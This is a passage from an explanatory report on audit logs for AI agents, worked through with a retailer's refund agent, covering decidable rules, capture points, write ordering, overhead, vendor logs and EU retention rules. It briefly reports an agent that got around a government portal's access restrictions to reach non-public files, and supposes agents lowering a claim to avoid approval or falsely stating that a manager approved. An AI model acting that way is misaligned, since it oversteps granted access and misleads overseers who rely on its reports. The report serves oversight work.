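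The jug refund complied with all four. The total on the order was £18, the refund came two days after delivery, the two card numbers match, and there had been no refused attempt. An auditor can establish this from the record without asking anyone. With fields missing, the auditor can decide fewer of the rules:

| Missing from the record | Undecidable rules |
|---|---|
| Amount | Limit |
| Amount refunded so far | Limit |
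| Delivery date | Window |
| All times | Window |
| Destination card | Card |
| Refused attempts | Retry |
| Everything except the time, tool name, success code and response time | All four |

The last row is the debugging entry for the cracked mug. It proves that something happened but doesn't help with any of the rules.

Nian and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. Let π be a rule that a program can check, F the set of fields it requires, and L the log. If some field in F is missing from every record in L that could bear on the rule, then

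π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means undecidable, as opposed to "comply" or "violate". The proof is short. By definition, the auditor can decide π only if the relevant records, taken together, contain every field in F. One field is in none of them, so the auditor cannot decide π.

This is close to true by definition, and Nian and colleagues say it is not a deep result. But it has a large practical effect because the recorder uses the same fields every time. If the retailer leaves out the amount, the limit rule is undecidable for every refund the agent makes, and so is any other rule that uses the amount, such as a daily cap on damage claims.

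A field counts as missing only if it is absent from all the relevant records. If the refund record has no approval field but a manager's approval is recorded separately under case 9077, the auditor can use that record. The auditor may also be able to work out a missing rule version from the time of the refund, if the retailer keeps a dated history of its rules and did not introduce the new version gradually.

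The proposition is also stricter than an auditor would be in practice. The limit rule requires the approval field, so by the formal definition the rule is undecidable when that field is missing. Yet an £18 refund complied whether or not anyone approved it. The missing field matters only for refunds that take the total above £20, which are the ones an auditor most wants to check.

Some rules can't be checked from the record, even with extra fields. The retailer probably wants the agent to refund only goods that arrived damaged, but somebody has to look at the photo and judge whether they did. Nian and colleagues confine their framework to rules that a program can check and leave the rest as an open problem. Mih lets a judgement affect the result only after someone has turned it into a defined test. For example, the retailer could require a score of at least 0.8 from a program that looks for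 damage in photos. An auditor could then always check whether the score was high enough, but the jug might still have been intact when it was.

In Mih's method, the checking program also must not call a model while it runs, so it can use the damage score only if the record already contains it. Two auditors with the same records and definitions therefore reach the same result, which they might not if each ran a model on the photo again.

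### Measuring a small log

Suppose the agent proposes ten refunds in one hour, and the software allows eight and refuses two. The log has a record of each of the eight payments but none of the refusals. To reconstruct a refund, an auditor needs five fields, which are the order, amount, destination, time and result. Six of the records have all five. The other two records lack the amount and destination because an older version of the recorder wrote them.

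Action coverage = 8/10 = 80%

Record fidelity = (6 × 5/5 + 2 × 3/5) / 8 = 90%

Suppose also that every record has the delivery date, the card used to pay, the amount refunded so far and the approval status, and that nobody approved any of the refunds. The auditor can then tell whether all eight refunds followed the window rule. If the six complete records show no violations, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the limit and card rules, because the other two records are incomplete. But a single recorded refund of £25 would show that the agent broke the limit rule, even with gaps in other records. The auditor can't check the retry rule because the refusals are missing.

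Decidable rules = 1/4 = 25%

A log with 80% coverage and 90% fidelity makes only a quarter of the rules decidable. Updating the old recorder would raise fidelity to 100% and the share of decidable rules to 75%. Also logging the refusals would raise both coverage and the share of decidable rules to 100%.

The proposition does not apply to the limit rule here because six records contain the amount, but the auditor still cannot check the other two refunds. A retailer should therefore test the records its software writes, not only the list of fields in the design.

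The retailer cannot calculate action coverage from the log alone, because the log does not contain all ten proposals. Counting only the logged actions will always give 100%. The payment provider's ledger would confirm the eight payments but does not record the refusals, so the retailer needs a separate count of proposals, perhaps from the software that receives the agent's tool calls.

### Refused attempts, retries and fallbacks

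Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or was getting around the policy.

Refunds can raise the same doubt. Suppose a customer claims £30 for a jug and a tray. The agent proposes £30, and the software blocks the refund because nobody has approved it. The agent then rereads the policy and proposes £18 for the jug alone. The lower proposal might be a sensible partial refund or a way to avoid asking for approval.

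Suppose the case took nine steps in four stages: three steps to look up the order, one for the refused proposal, four to revise the claim and one to pay. A log with only the lookups and the payment has a phase coverage of 50% and a gap burden of five steps. The five missing steps contain nearly all the evidence about why the agent changed the amount.

On 18 June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and reached files that were not public. Services Australia received no notice until 10 September. The article argues that an agent should not treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route without anyone seeing the change. A retailer could search for payments that follow a refusal on the same order, but only if it logs the refusals.

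Retries after a technical failure belong in the log because they can cause double payments. If the payment tool times out during an £18 refund, the money may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again and both attempts succeed, the customer receives £36. An auditor can find the double payment if both attempts are logged under one case number, but if only the second is logged, it looks like an ordinary refund.

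Operators may use a backup model when the usual one is unavailable, so the record has to name the model that made the decision, which may not be the one in the configuration file. Otherwise a fault in the backup model will look like an occasional fault in the main one.

The *Agent Audit Trail* draft, which Sharif revised in August, now distinguishes five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. It also lists nine reason codes for denials, such as a missing permission or an expired timestamp, and operators can add their own. With fixed codes, an auditor can count denials by cause, which is much harder with free text.

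The agent's refusals are the easiest actions to miss. When the agent turns a customer down, it may only write a reply, leaving no tool call to record. To include refusals in the log, the retailer can require the agent to decline claims through a tool that takes the order number and a reason from a fixed list.

When a stage is absent from the log, it may never have happened, or the recorder may have missed it. Nian and colleagues therefore suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each stage. For the same reason, the sample record has "Refused attempts: none" instead of an empty field.

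### Records held by other parties

The retailer's agent sees only part of a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each party record its own part. The customer's side produces interaction records of requests and approvals. The agent produces action records of what it does and delegation records of work it hands to others. Outside services record what they did. An authorisation transition record marks a change in what an agent may do, such as when the retailer raised the limit from £20 to £30 in June.

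All these records share identifiers so that an auditor can link them. Suppose a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Unless the records connect the request to each handover and to the final booking, the user cannot find out which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

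A retailer with one agent and one payment provider may need only the provider's reference number and the case number to match its records with the provider's. If the agent starts sending photos to a second agent for a damage check, the retailer will also need a delegation record, because the second agent's mistake may be the only reason a refund was wrong.

### The history of the model and its approvals

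The sample record gives a deployment number, 31, instead of most of the deployment's details. The model's training, tests and approvals are the same for thousands of refunds, so copying them into each record would make the log much larger without adding information. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a separate log for this history. Each event in it has a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

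Software records some events, such as a finished deployment or a changed prompt, and people enter the others. An approval might authorise a model version for use, a risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example about licensing. The entries people make show who made the decision, why, what it applies to and under what conditions.

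In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer follows a bank chatbot's advice on a mortgage and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable. With such a trail, investigators could look up which model version was live at the time, which prompt it used, and who had approved it. In the jug case, the auditor would look up deployment 31 and might find that the head of customer service approved it for refunds of up to £20. A waiver that put off testing the agent's refusals until April would also be relevant to any complaint about a refusal in March.

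The deployment number is useful only if it changes whenever the model or its configuration does. If a supplier updates the model without changing its name, refund records from before and after the update will point to the same entry. The retailer should therefore ask its supplier to report every version change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier unwilling to share its logs could publish signed references to particular entries, with a few non-sensitive details such as the model version.

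This kind of trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If refunds doubled on Tuesday after someone changed the prompt on Monday evening, the auditor would have good reason to suspect the change but would still have to test whether it was the cause. Nian and colleagues also point out that the trail covers the life of the model but not the agent's tool calls, and that it includes approvals without specifying how to check them against rules. The retailer needs both logs, linked by the deployment number. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source version, which is good evidence that the trail is practical to add to existing software but does not show how much it would help a real investigation.

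### Existing lists of fields

An operator does not have to start from nothing. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* is guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, and it sets out what to log about an agent's decisions. Sharif's draft defines a format with 12 required fields and 15 optional ones. They overlap less than one might expect:

| Item | FINOS | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
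| Which agent acted | No field | Required |
| Model version | No field | Optional |
| Inputs | Data, sources, times and quality | Optional, as a hash |
| Tool arguments | Yes, with the reasons for their values | Within a required field that varies by type of action |
| Rules | The rules and policies considered | No general field |
| Result | Decision, action and later effects | Required, as one of five outcomes |
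| How to undo | No field | No general field |

FINOS focuses on why the agent made its decision, which suits a bank that has to explain itself to regulators. Sharif focuses on who did what and when, in a format that different systems can exchange. A retailer that filled in only Sharif's general fields could not check the £20 limit, so it would have to add the amount and the rule version to the part of the record that varies by type of action.

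Sharif uses hashes to keep personal data out of the log. If somebody later produces a photo, the auditor can compare its hash with the logged one to confirm that the agent received the same photo. But nobody can reconstruct the photo from its hash, so the retailer has to keep the original elsewhere for as long as an auditor might need it. The record should contain the actual value of anything a rule uses directly, such as an amount or a date.

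The IETF drafts have little official standing. The drafts by Sharif, by Mih, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are all individual submissions, which anyone may publish, and each lapses after six months unless its author renews it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), submitted in May, requested an IETF session on agent auditing, the kind of meeting that often precedes a working group. The request was marked "Declined" on 6 July.

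Agreement on field names would not be enough. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written implementations agreed on fewer than half of the shared test cases, partly because of a condition that neither side had stated. For now, a retailer would do better to base its fields on its own rules and convert them to a standard format if one emerges.

Infosecurity Magazine suggests a quick test for gaps in the records. The test is to pick one agent and one consequential action from last week, then use only existing records to establish who the agent was, what it could do, why the system permitted the action, what influenced it and how the sequence unfolded. A retailer should repeat the test with a refusal, since its records of refusals are likely to be less complete.

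### The agent's stated reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, and people disagree about whether the record should include it. FINOS guidance describes four levels of logging, from almost none to a full audit trail. At the second-highest level, which FINOS recommends for customer-facing decisions, the agent generates an explanation before each tool call and the system logs it.

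The agent's explanations could help the retailer in two ways. A customer who expected £14 but received £8 might learn from one, for example, that the agent deducted a discount. The explanations could also help the retailer find a repeated fault. If 300 explanations in one morning cite a 14-day returns window and the policy allows 30 days, the retailer has found the misreading and can search for it. The amounts and outcomes alone would show only that refusals had risen.

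FINOS acknowledges that the reasoning may be incomplete, because some suppliers hide part of what their models generate, and that the extra text costs money. If each explanation takes 200 tokens (word fragments), 10,000 decisions a day would produce two million extra tokens. Fuller records also cost more to store and expose more personal data. A written explanation also may not describe the real cause of the decision.

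The main objection concerns authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, should decide whether to allow an action and record that decision. Mih takes a similar position, in which an agent proposes an action, a fixed check or a person decides whether to allow it, and the auditor later verifies that decision.

This separation is needed because an agent can be wrong about its own authority. A refund agent could mistake a user's words for permission, as Anthropic's classifier did, and write "the manager has approved this" when only the customer has said so. An auditor who accepted that sentence as an approval would pass a refund that nobody authorised. The auditor should treat the agent's statement as a reason to look for the manager's own approval record.

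These positions are compatible if the log keeps the two kinds of text apart. The retailer can store the explanation in a field labeled as the agent's statement and leave that field out of every rule check. It can test this by deleting all the explanations from a copy of the log and rerunning the checks, which should give the same verdicts.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* describes a system that would have difficulty passing this test, because an auditor relies heavily on the agent's own logged reason to judge whether an action belonged in the lowest tier. The retailer avoids this problem because ordinary software assigns the tier from the amount and the order history, which are both in the record.

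## Where and when to capture the record

The £18 refund for the broken jug leaves traces in several places besides the agent's own explanation. The software that runs the agent handles every tool call, and a gateway, if the retailer has one, passes each request on to the right tool. The payment provider then records the refund in its own ledger. A recorder can take its entries from any of these points, but each shows only part of the refund.

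| Capture point | What it has on the jug refund | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "I have refunded £18 for your jug" | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong |
| The software that runs the agent | The customer's message, the order, the photo, the proposed refund and the payment tool's reply | Whatever happens after the tool replies, and refunds made by another route |
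| A gateway between agent and tools | The exact request for £18, the rule's decision and the tool's reply | The customer's message, and any call that avoids the gateway |
| The payment provider | £18 sent to the card ending 4417, and when | Refusals, reasons and rule versions |

The agent's account is the easiest to collect, since the retailer only has to tell the agent to write a line after each refund. But the model may omit the line or lack accurate information about what happened. For example, if the payment tool times out, the agent may still write that the customer has the money.

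The software that runs the agent is better placed to capture the record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this software typically works. The model returns a structured response, and the software extracts the tool call and its arguments, runs the tool, and adds the output to the list of messages the model reads next. One program therefore has the tool call, the output and the customer's message. The recorder should copy from this internal list, because the conversation the customer sees may leave out tool calls and intermediate results.

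*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes logging at this point as inconsistent across current agent frameworks, and proposes keeping the logging code in one place and attaching it to each function with a one-line annotation. A programmer who adds a tool could still leave out the annotation. Even if every tool is annotated, the software records only the calls it makes itself. If the agent starts a script that pays 50 refunds, the log may have a single entry for the script.

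A gateway can record calls from several agents in one format and apply the refund rule where it records the decision. However, a call may bypass the gateway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no standard that ensures every tool call passes through an independent control. The retailer can largely ensure this itself by keeping the payment credential in the gateway, so that the agent has no other way to pay.

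The provider's ledger covers all refunds, including those that staff make by hand. If the gateway recorded 7,412 payments on Tuesday and the provider's ledger has 7,415, either three payments bypassed the gateway or their records were lost. A daily comparison takes little work. For a retailer with one agent, the gateway and the software that runs the agent may be the same program, and its records plus the ledger will usually be enough.

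### The order of writing

The recorder should write an entry with the exact request and the decision before each payment, and a second entry with the outcome afterward. Without the first entry, a crash between the payment and the second entry would leave no record of the payment. The second is needed because an auditor can't tell from the request and decision alone whether the money went out.

Anthropic documents such a pair of events for Cowork, its agent for office work. One records the permission decision on a tool call, and the other records that the tool has finished. Yu's design adds a separate entry for errors, but in its short code example that entry sets only the action, the phase and the error message. The session and time keep their default values, so an auditor could not match the error to the call that caused it. Both entries for a refund need the same record number.

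The first entry helps only if it reaches storage before the payment goes out. Claude Code exports events every five seconds by default, according to *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to collecting its usage data. If the machine fails between exports, entries could be lost even though the actions happened. That is tolerable for measuring usage, but a payment system should confirm that the first entry is on disk before it releases the money.

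If an auditor finds the first entry for a refund but no outcome, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through just before the recorder crashed. The tool may still be waiting for a reply, or the recorder may have written the outcome and then lost it. An operator could pay the customer twice by assuming the payment failed and sending it again, or leave the customer without a refund by assuming it succeeded.

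If the log shows that an agent started a payment but not whether it went through, staff can check with the payment provider, as long as the first entry contains a reference number that also went to the provider. They search for that number and add the missing outcome as a new entry. They should leave the original gap visible, because a cluster of gaps on one afternoon is evidence of a fault in the recorder.

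How long to wait for a confirmation depends on the action. The jug refund joins a batch at 23:00, so a missing confirmation is normal at noon, but somebody should look into it if it is still missing the next morning. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which a separate auditing program reads the log on a schedule and reports entries with no recorded outcome. A retailer could do the same with a query that lists refunds still open after 12 hours.

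In Jing's design, each approval is valid for one use, and the program that carries out the action also records that the approval has been used. If a different program had to record this and failed, the approval could look unused, and the agent could use it again.

### When the log cannot be written

Disks fill up and network connections drop, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether the agent stops or carries on when the recorder fails.

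The main reason to stop refunds during a log outage is that the retailer lets small ones through unchecked because it can examine them later. Without the log it can't, so these refunds would be neither checked beforehand nor recorded. The £20 limit may also fail. If the software reads the log to total the earlier refunds on an order, an outage could let the agent pay the same claim again. A rule that depends on the log has to block payments whenever the log is unavailable.

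The reason to let the agent carry on while the recorder is down is that the expected loss is small. At 10,000 decisions a day, the agent handles about 417 an hour. If 0.5% are wrong and each error costs £20, the expected loss is about £42 an hour. Even with a working log, the retailer would have noticed only some of those errors. Stopping the agent would keep several hundred customers waiting. But £42 is an average, and a fault that brings down the recorder might also affect the agent. At worst, the agent could pay out more than £8,000 in that hour with no record of why.

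Because refunds go out in a nightly batch, the retailer can hold back unlogged refunds without stopping the agent. During a log outage, the agent can keep accepting claims and store the entries temporarily, while the program that sends the batch pays only refunds with a complete first entry in the main log. An outage at 14:00 delays no refunds if the log is working again by 23:00. Order lookups can continue regardless because they move no money, but the agent should count them so that the size of the gap in the log is known.

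An operator should test whichever behaviour it chooses. Jing ran 32 test cases with deliberate faults, including a log that the system could not write to, missing or damaged policy files, and malformed requests. The system failed closed, meaning that it refused to act, in 87.5% of them. That rate covers all the faults together, so it doesn't measure how the system handles a broken log. At one point the rate fell to 81.2%, but only because a software change had stopped one of the simulated faults from taking effect. A retailer that simulates a full disk should first confirm that the recorder can't write.

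In commercial products, whether an agent can continue after a failure depends on which component failed. If the classifier that approves actions in Cowork runs but gives no usable verdict, or cannot run or finish, Cowork denies the action and records which of the two happened. Anthropic tells administrators who receive no exported events from Claude Code to look for errors in a debug log, which implies that the agent keeps working when the export fails. An operator that wants its agent to stop when the export fails would have to add that behaviour.

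### What recording costs in time

The best-known figure for overhead comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. The delay was at most 14.7 ms for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 ms for 99%. Aegis would add about 17 ms to a refund that needs two tool calls, one to look up the order and one to pay. A customer would not notice this delay, because a model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

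That time covers extracting the text of the call, a network round trip, classifying the risk and applying the rules. Nian and colleagues do not list writing the signed record to disk among these steps, so a recorder that waits for the disk may take longer. They made the 1,000 calls one after another, so their result is little evidence of the delay when many agents call at once. Aegis also stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the retailer used it to block actions as well as record them, it would hold up 120 of the 10,000 refunds at that rate.

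Jing's study gives better evidence on load. It tested a system with separate programs for planning, approving, executing and auditing an agent's actions. The programs all wrote to one append-only text file, with one entry per line. The main benchmark ran 313 cases in sequence on a single Windows machine. In the three most complete versions of the system, the log contained every approval decision, execution, receipt and closing entry.

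The log did much worse when several programs wrote to it at once, losing 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also torn, meaning an entry was incomplete or mixed up with another. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so an ordinary search would not have revealed the damage.

Jing then made each program lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the data reached the disk. With this change, no entries were lost in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, so a write that had taken 2 ms would take about 9 ms, which is a small delay for a retailer.

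The retailer's agent makes a decision about every nine seconds on average, so its writes would collide less often than those in a test designed to cause collisions. But collisions are most likely when the agent is busy, such as when a fault produces a rush of wrong refunds. The losses also come from one independent researcher's implementation and may not apply to a log in an ordinary database, which should already handle simultaneous writes. The retailer can run the same test in an afternoon by having eight programs each write 1,000 numbered entries and then counting the entries in the log.

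Reading also slowed as the log grew. With 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 ms and a recent one took 164 ms. Searching backwards from the end of the file cut the time for recent records to 0.83 ms, but the oldest still took 228 ms because the program had to read the whole file. If each of the retailer's decisions produces three entries, the log will pass 50,000 lines on the second day.

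This matters because the software has to check for earlier refunds on an order before it pays. With a 30-day returns window, it may have to search up to 900,000 lines. If search time kept growing in proportion, a search that found nothing would take about four seconds, far longer than the delay from Aegis. An index by order number avoids the need to search every line.

Recording less is another way to save time and storage. Surapani and colleagues mention designs that keep a full history for high-risk actions and a summary for low-risk ones. For the refund agent, a summary of the order lookups would probably be enough, but the payments need full records.

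### What commercial products record

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell companies agents whose records administrators can export, but much of this recording is off by default. Claude Code sends no usage events to a customer's own monitoring system until an administrator enables them, and even then it leaves out the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls by default. Developers can disable the events unless the administrator has locked that setting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does keep transcripts on the user's machine by default, but they are in plain text and spread across many laptops, so they make a poor central record.

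According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends events to a company only after an administrator gives an address for them. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending such data to monitoring software. The events show which tool ran, whether it succeeded, and whether a user approved the action, rejected it or had already given permission. Current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments unless the company turns them on, and events from sessions started on the web or a phone never include them. By default, an administrator could see that a payment tool ran successfully but not how much it paid.

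Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface through which companies on its Enterprise plan retrieve records, provides fuller transcripts. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the addition of those two products as closing a gap. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists the gaps that remain:

- It excludes Claude Code sessions that use an API key or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, as well as Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's own cloud.
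- By default it cuts each tool input, and each text entry in a tool's result, to 10,000 bytes. Administrators can request up to about 1 MiB.
- It replaces images with a placeholder and leaves out the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model.

For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic captures the requests as they reach its servers, so the transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If a command deletes 40 files and prints nothing, the transcript contains only the command and its empty output.

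These transcripts also exist only for periods when the Compliance API was on. In its training material for administrators, Anthropic advises companies to enable recording before giving staff access, because nobody can add the missing records later.

Companies can lose records during export as well. New activity takes a few minutes to appear in the Compliance API. If a program requests only sessions updated since its last run, it can permanently miss a session whose final entry had not yet appeared at that time. Anthropic recommends that each search cover activity from a few minutes before the previous search began, with duplicates then removed.

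OpenAI has offered a similar service, the Compliance Logs Platform, since December 2025. It is available on Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI describes the logs as unchangeable files, each covering a period of time, that become available within minutes. They include administrators' actions, logins and the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Documentation from Elastic, whose software imports the files, also lists Codex's tool calls, prompts and responses, as well as the runs and outside connections of agents that a company builds inside ChatGPT.

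Fivetran's software can fetch only the last 30 days of OpenAI's files, according to its *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, so a company that wants a longer record has to copy them regularly. Codex tasks that run in the cloud send no data from users' devices, according to Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, so monitoring on laptops will miss them. OpenAI's files do include these tasks, but only afterwards, too late to block anything.

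The most important gap for the retailer is that vendors' logs don't cover agents a company builds for itself. Enkrypt AI, which sells security software for such agents, notes that traffic from applications built on OpenAI's API does not pass through the ChatGPT Enterprise logs. Anthropic's session transcripts likewise cover only its own apps and agents. A custom refund agent would appear in neither, even if the retailer fully recorded its staff's use of ChatGPT and Claude. The retailer has to build or buy a recorder for its own agents, and should ask any cloud provider that hosts the model what the provider logs and which logging is on by default.

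### Joining records from several agents

Even with one agent, a single request can produce many log entries. Cowork gives every event that follows from one user prompt the same prompt number, so an investigator can collect them with one search. It also numbers the events within a session, but this count restarts when a session resumes. An investigator who sorts by event number alone could put an event from the afternoon before one from the morning. Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the event number only to order events with the same time.

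Joining records from different programs requires passing an identifier between them. Claude Code can pass each command it runs a trace identifier, a number that marks everything in one chain of work. If the command produces its own records, monitoring software can then place them under the tool call that started the command. But Anthropic notes that when a person uses Claude Code interactively, it ignores any trace identifier from the program that launched it, so its records don't join the earlier chain.

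The retailer can do most of this with the case number. Suppose the refund agent sends the photo of the jug to a supplier's damage-checking agent. If the request includes case number 9077 and the supplier stores it with its own record, the retailer can later ask the supplier for the model version and score behind the answer.

When one party's part is missing, the others can still answer some questions:

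| Missing part | What the remaining records can still show | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The damage checker's | That the refund stayed within the limit and the returns window | Why an intact jug passed the check |
| The payment provider's | What the retailer asked the provider to pay | Whether the customer received it |
| The retailer's | That £18 went to a card | Which rule allowed it, and who asked |

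Leaving a handover out of the log can also shift blame to the wrong agent. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then uses an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log has only the second agent's call, that agent looks responsible for a task that the first one started. Aegis has this weakness because it records the program that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. The identifier can also be lost when somebody copies an agent's output into an email or a support ticket.

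The problem is still largely unsolved between organisations. Surapani and colleagues found that existing methods for attributing actions work well within one organisation but fail at its boundary, where each party can verify only its own part and nobody holds all the records. Mismatched clocks add to the difficulty. If the supplier's clock runs 30 seconds slow, its reply may appear to come before the retailer's request, so the retailer needs the shared number to put them in order.

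Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover some of the missing information from the text itself. The method, implicit execution tracing, adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right keys can tell which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82–87% of text fragments correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods.

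The method can't restore a missing refund record, because it shows who wrote a passage, not what a payment tool did. It also works only if every agent's operator installed it beforehand. The retailer would do better to agree on a contract before it sends the supplier the first photo, requiring the supplier to store the case number, model version and score and to hand them over on request.

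## How long to keep records and who may read them

The retailer and the supplier of the damage check can produce their records only if they still have them when someone asks. Customers usually complain within weeks, but an auditor may want a record months later and a court years later. Keeping every record indefinitely would meet all these needs, but the store of customers' messages, photos and card details would keep growing. The law sets a minimum retention period for some AI systems, and operators of the rest have to choose their own.

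### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy, requires high-risk systems to log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help show when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and events needed to monitor it on the market and in use.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the retention rule for providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have the same six-month minimum under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide. These articles set no maximum. The upper limit comes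 from data protection law, which lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that a system already in service on the relevant start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

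The Act classifies whole systems rather than single actions. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the class depends on what the system is for. Suppose a lender's agent assesses credit applications and also emails applicants to confirm that their documents arrived. The email is a low-risk action, but it comes from a high-risk system. The logging duty therefore covers the email as far as it is relevant to the purposes in Article 12, for example if it went to the wrong applicant.

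Many agents are not covered by such a duty. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the minimal-risk class and chatbots in the class above, where the main obligation is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A refund agent probably belongs with the chatbots, so the Act would not require the retailer to log its refunds. A shop that sells only in Britain is probably outside the Act. The Act could require logs if the retailer sold in the EU and let the agent judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because credit scoring is a high-risk use.

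For one use, Article 12 lists the fields a log must have. A system for remote biometric identification, such as one that matches faces on camera against a watch list, must record at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database it searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The list leaves out inputs that produced no match, so an auditor could not use the required minimum to study people the system missed. Article 19 has a separate rule for financial institutions, which keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

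Elsewhere, it is unsettled how detailed the records must be. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, asks whether assessors expect evidence for each action, for each session or as daily totals. The post, which promotes an open-source tool for overseeing agents, calls this the largest uncertainty that deployers report.

Technical standards may eventually answer the question. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to a 2026 edition of that standard but still lists the European version as a final draft. A separate European logging standard for the Act, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May (iTeh, *prEN 18229-1*).

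The law presumes compliance only when a system follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published for that purpose. By late October the European Parliament counted one such standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management. An operator can use ideas from the draft logging standards now, but following them does not give a system the legal presumption of compliance.

### The case against keeping everything

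A refund log also collects customers' personal details. A customer explaining why she missed the 30-day window may mention an operation or a bereavement, and her photo of a broken jug may show her kitchen and an envelope with her address. She gave these details to get £18 back, and the retailer needs a reason to keep them once the dispute is over.

Logs also record secrets. If a programming agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, a log of full tool results contains the password too. Anyone who can read the log can then use the password, even if they never had access to the original file.

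The log is worth stealing because it joins each order to the customer's messages, photo and card digits under one case number, while the order system holds only the orders. It would also show a thief which claims the agent pays without question, which would help anyone planning false ones. Staff may object to the log too, since it records what they approved and how quickly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance.

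Flux Point Studios, a vendor, advises companies covered by the Act to log only what the purposes in Article 12 require, and to replace names with codes where possible. The retailer can likewise log only what it needs to check its refund rules, answer complaints and find repeated faults.

### FINOS's logging tiers

FINOS lets the amount of logging vary with the stakes. Its four logging tiers are separate from the risk tiers for actions:

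| Logging tier | Suggested uses | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0: zero data retention | Low-stakes work with human oversight; software that people review; cases where a leak is a bigger worry than a missing audit trail | Basic security events, such as failed logins, and a written reason for keeping so little |
| 1: basic flow | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Prompts, data sources, times, tool calls, decisions and outcomes |
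| 2: explicit reasoning | Customer-facing or regulated decisions, significant business impact | All of tier 1, plus an explanation before each tool call |
| 3: full audit trail | High-risk financial transactions, fully autonomous systems, safety-critical uses | All of tier 2, plus fuller context, tamper-evident storage and live monitoring |

Zero retention can work for programming because a person reviews the code before it goes into use, and version control keeps the code and its history. Little is lost if nobody stores the conversation that produced the code.

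The same choice would leave the retailer unable to account for small refunds. In tier 0, human oversight replaces the audit trail, but the retailer has chosen not to check refunds of up to £20 beforehand. With neither a check nor a record, it could not tell a customer why the agent refused her claim or find other customers affected by the same misreading. Tier 0 is also risky when reviewers approve nearly everything, as the users and testers of Claude Code did, because their approvals are then weak evidence that anyone examined the work.

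The refund agent does not fit into any one tier. The sums it handles would put it in tier 0 or 1, its contact with customers in tier 2, and the fact that no human checks its decisions in tier 3. A reasonable mixture would be to log the tier 1 fields for every decision, use the tamper-evident storage from tier 3, and have the agent write explanations only when a customer gets less than they asked for. If that happens in 3,000 of the 10,000 daily decisions, the agent writes 70% fewer explanations than if it explained every decision.

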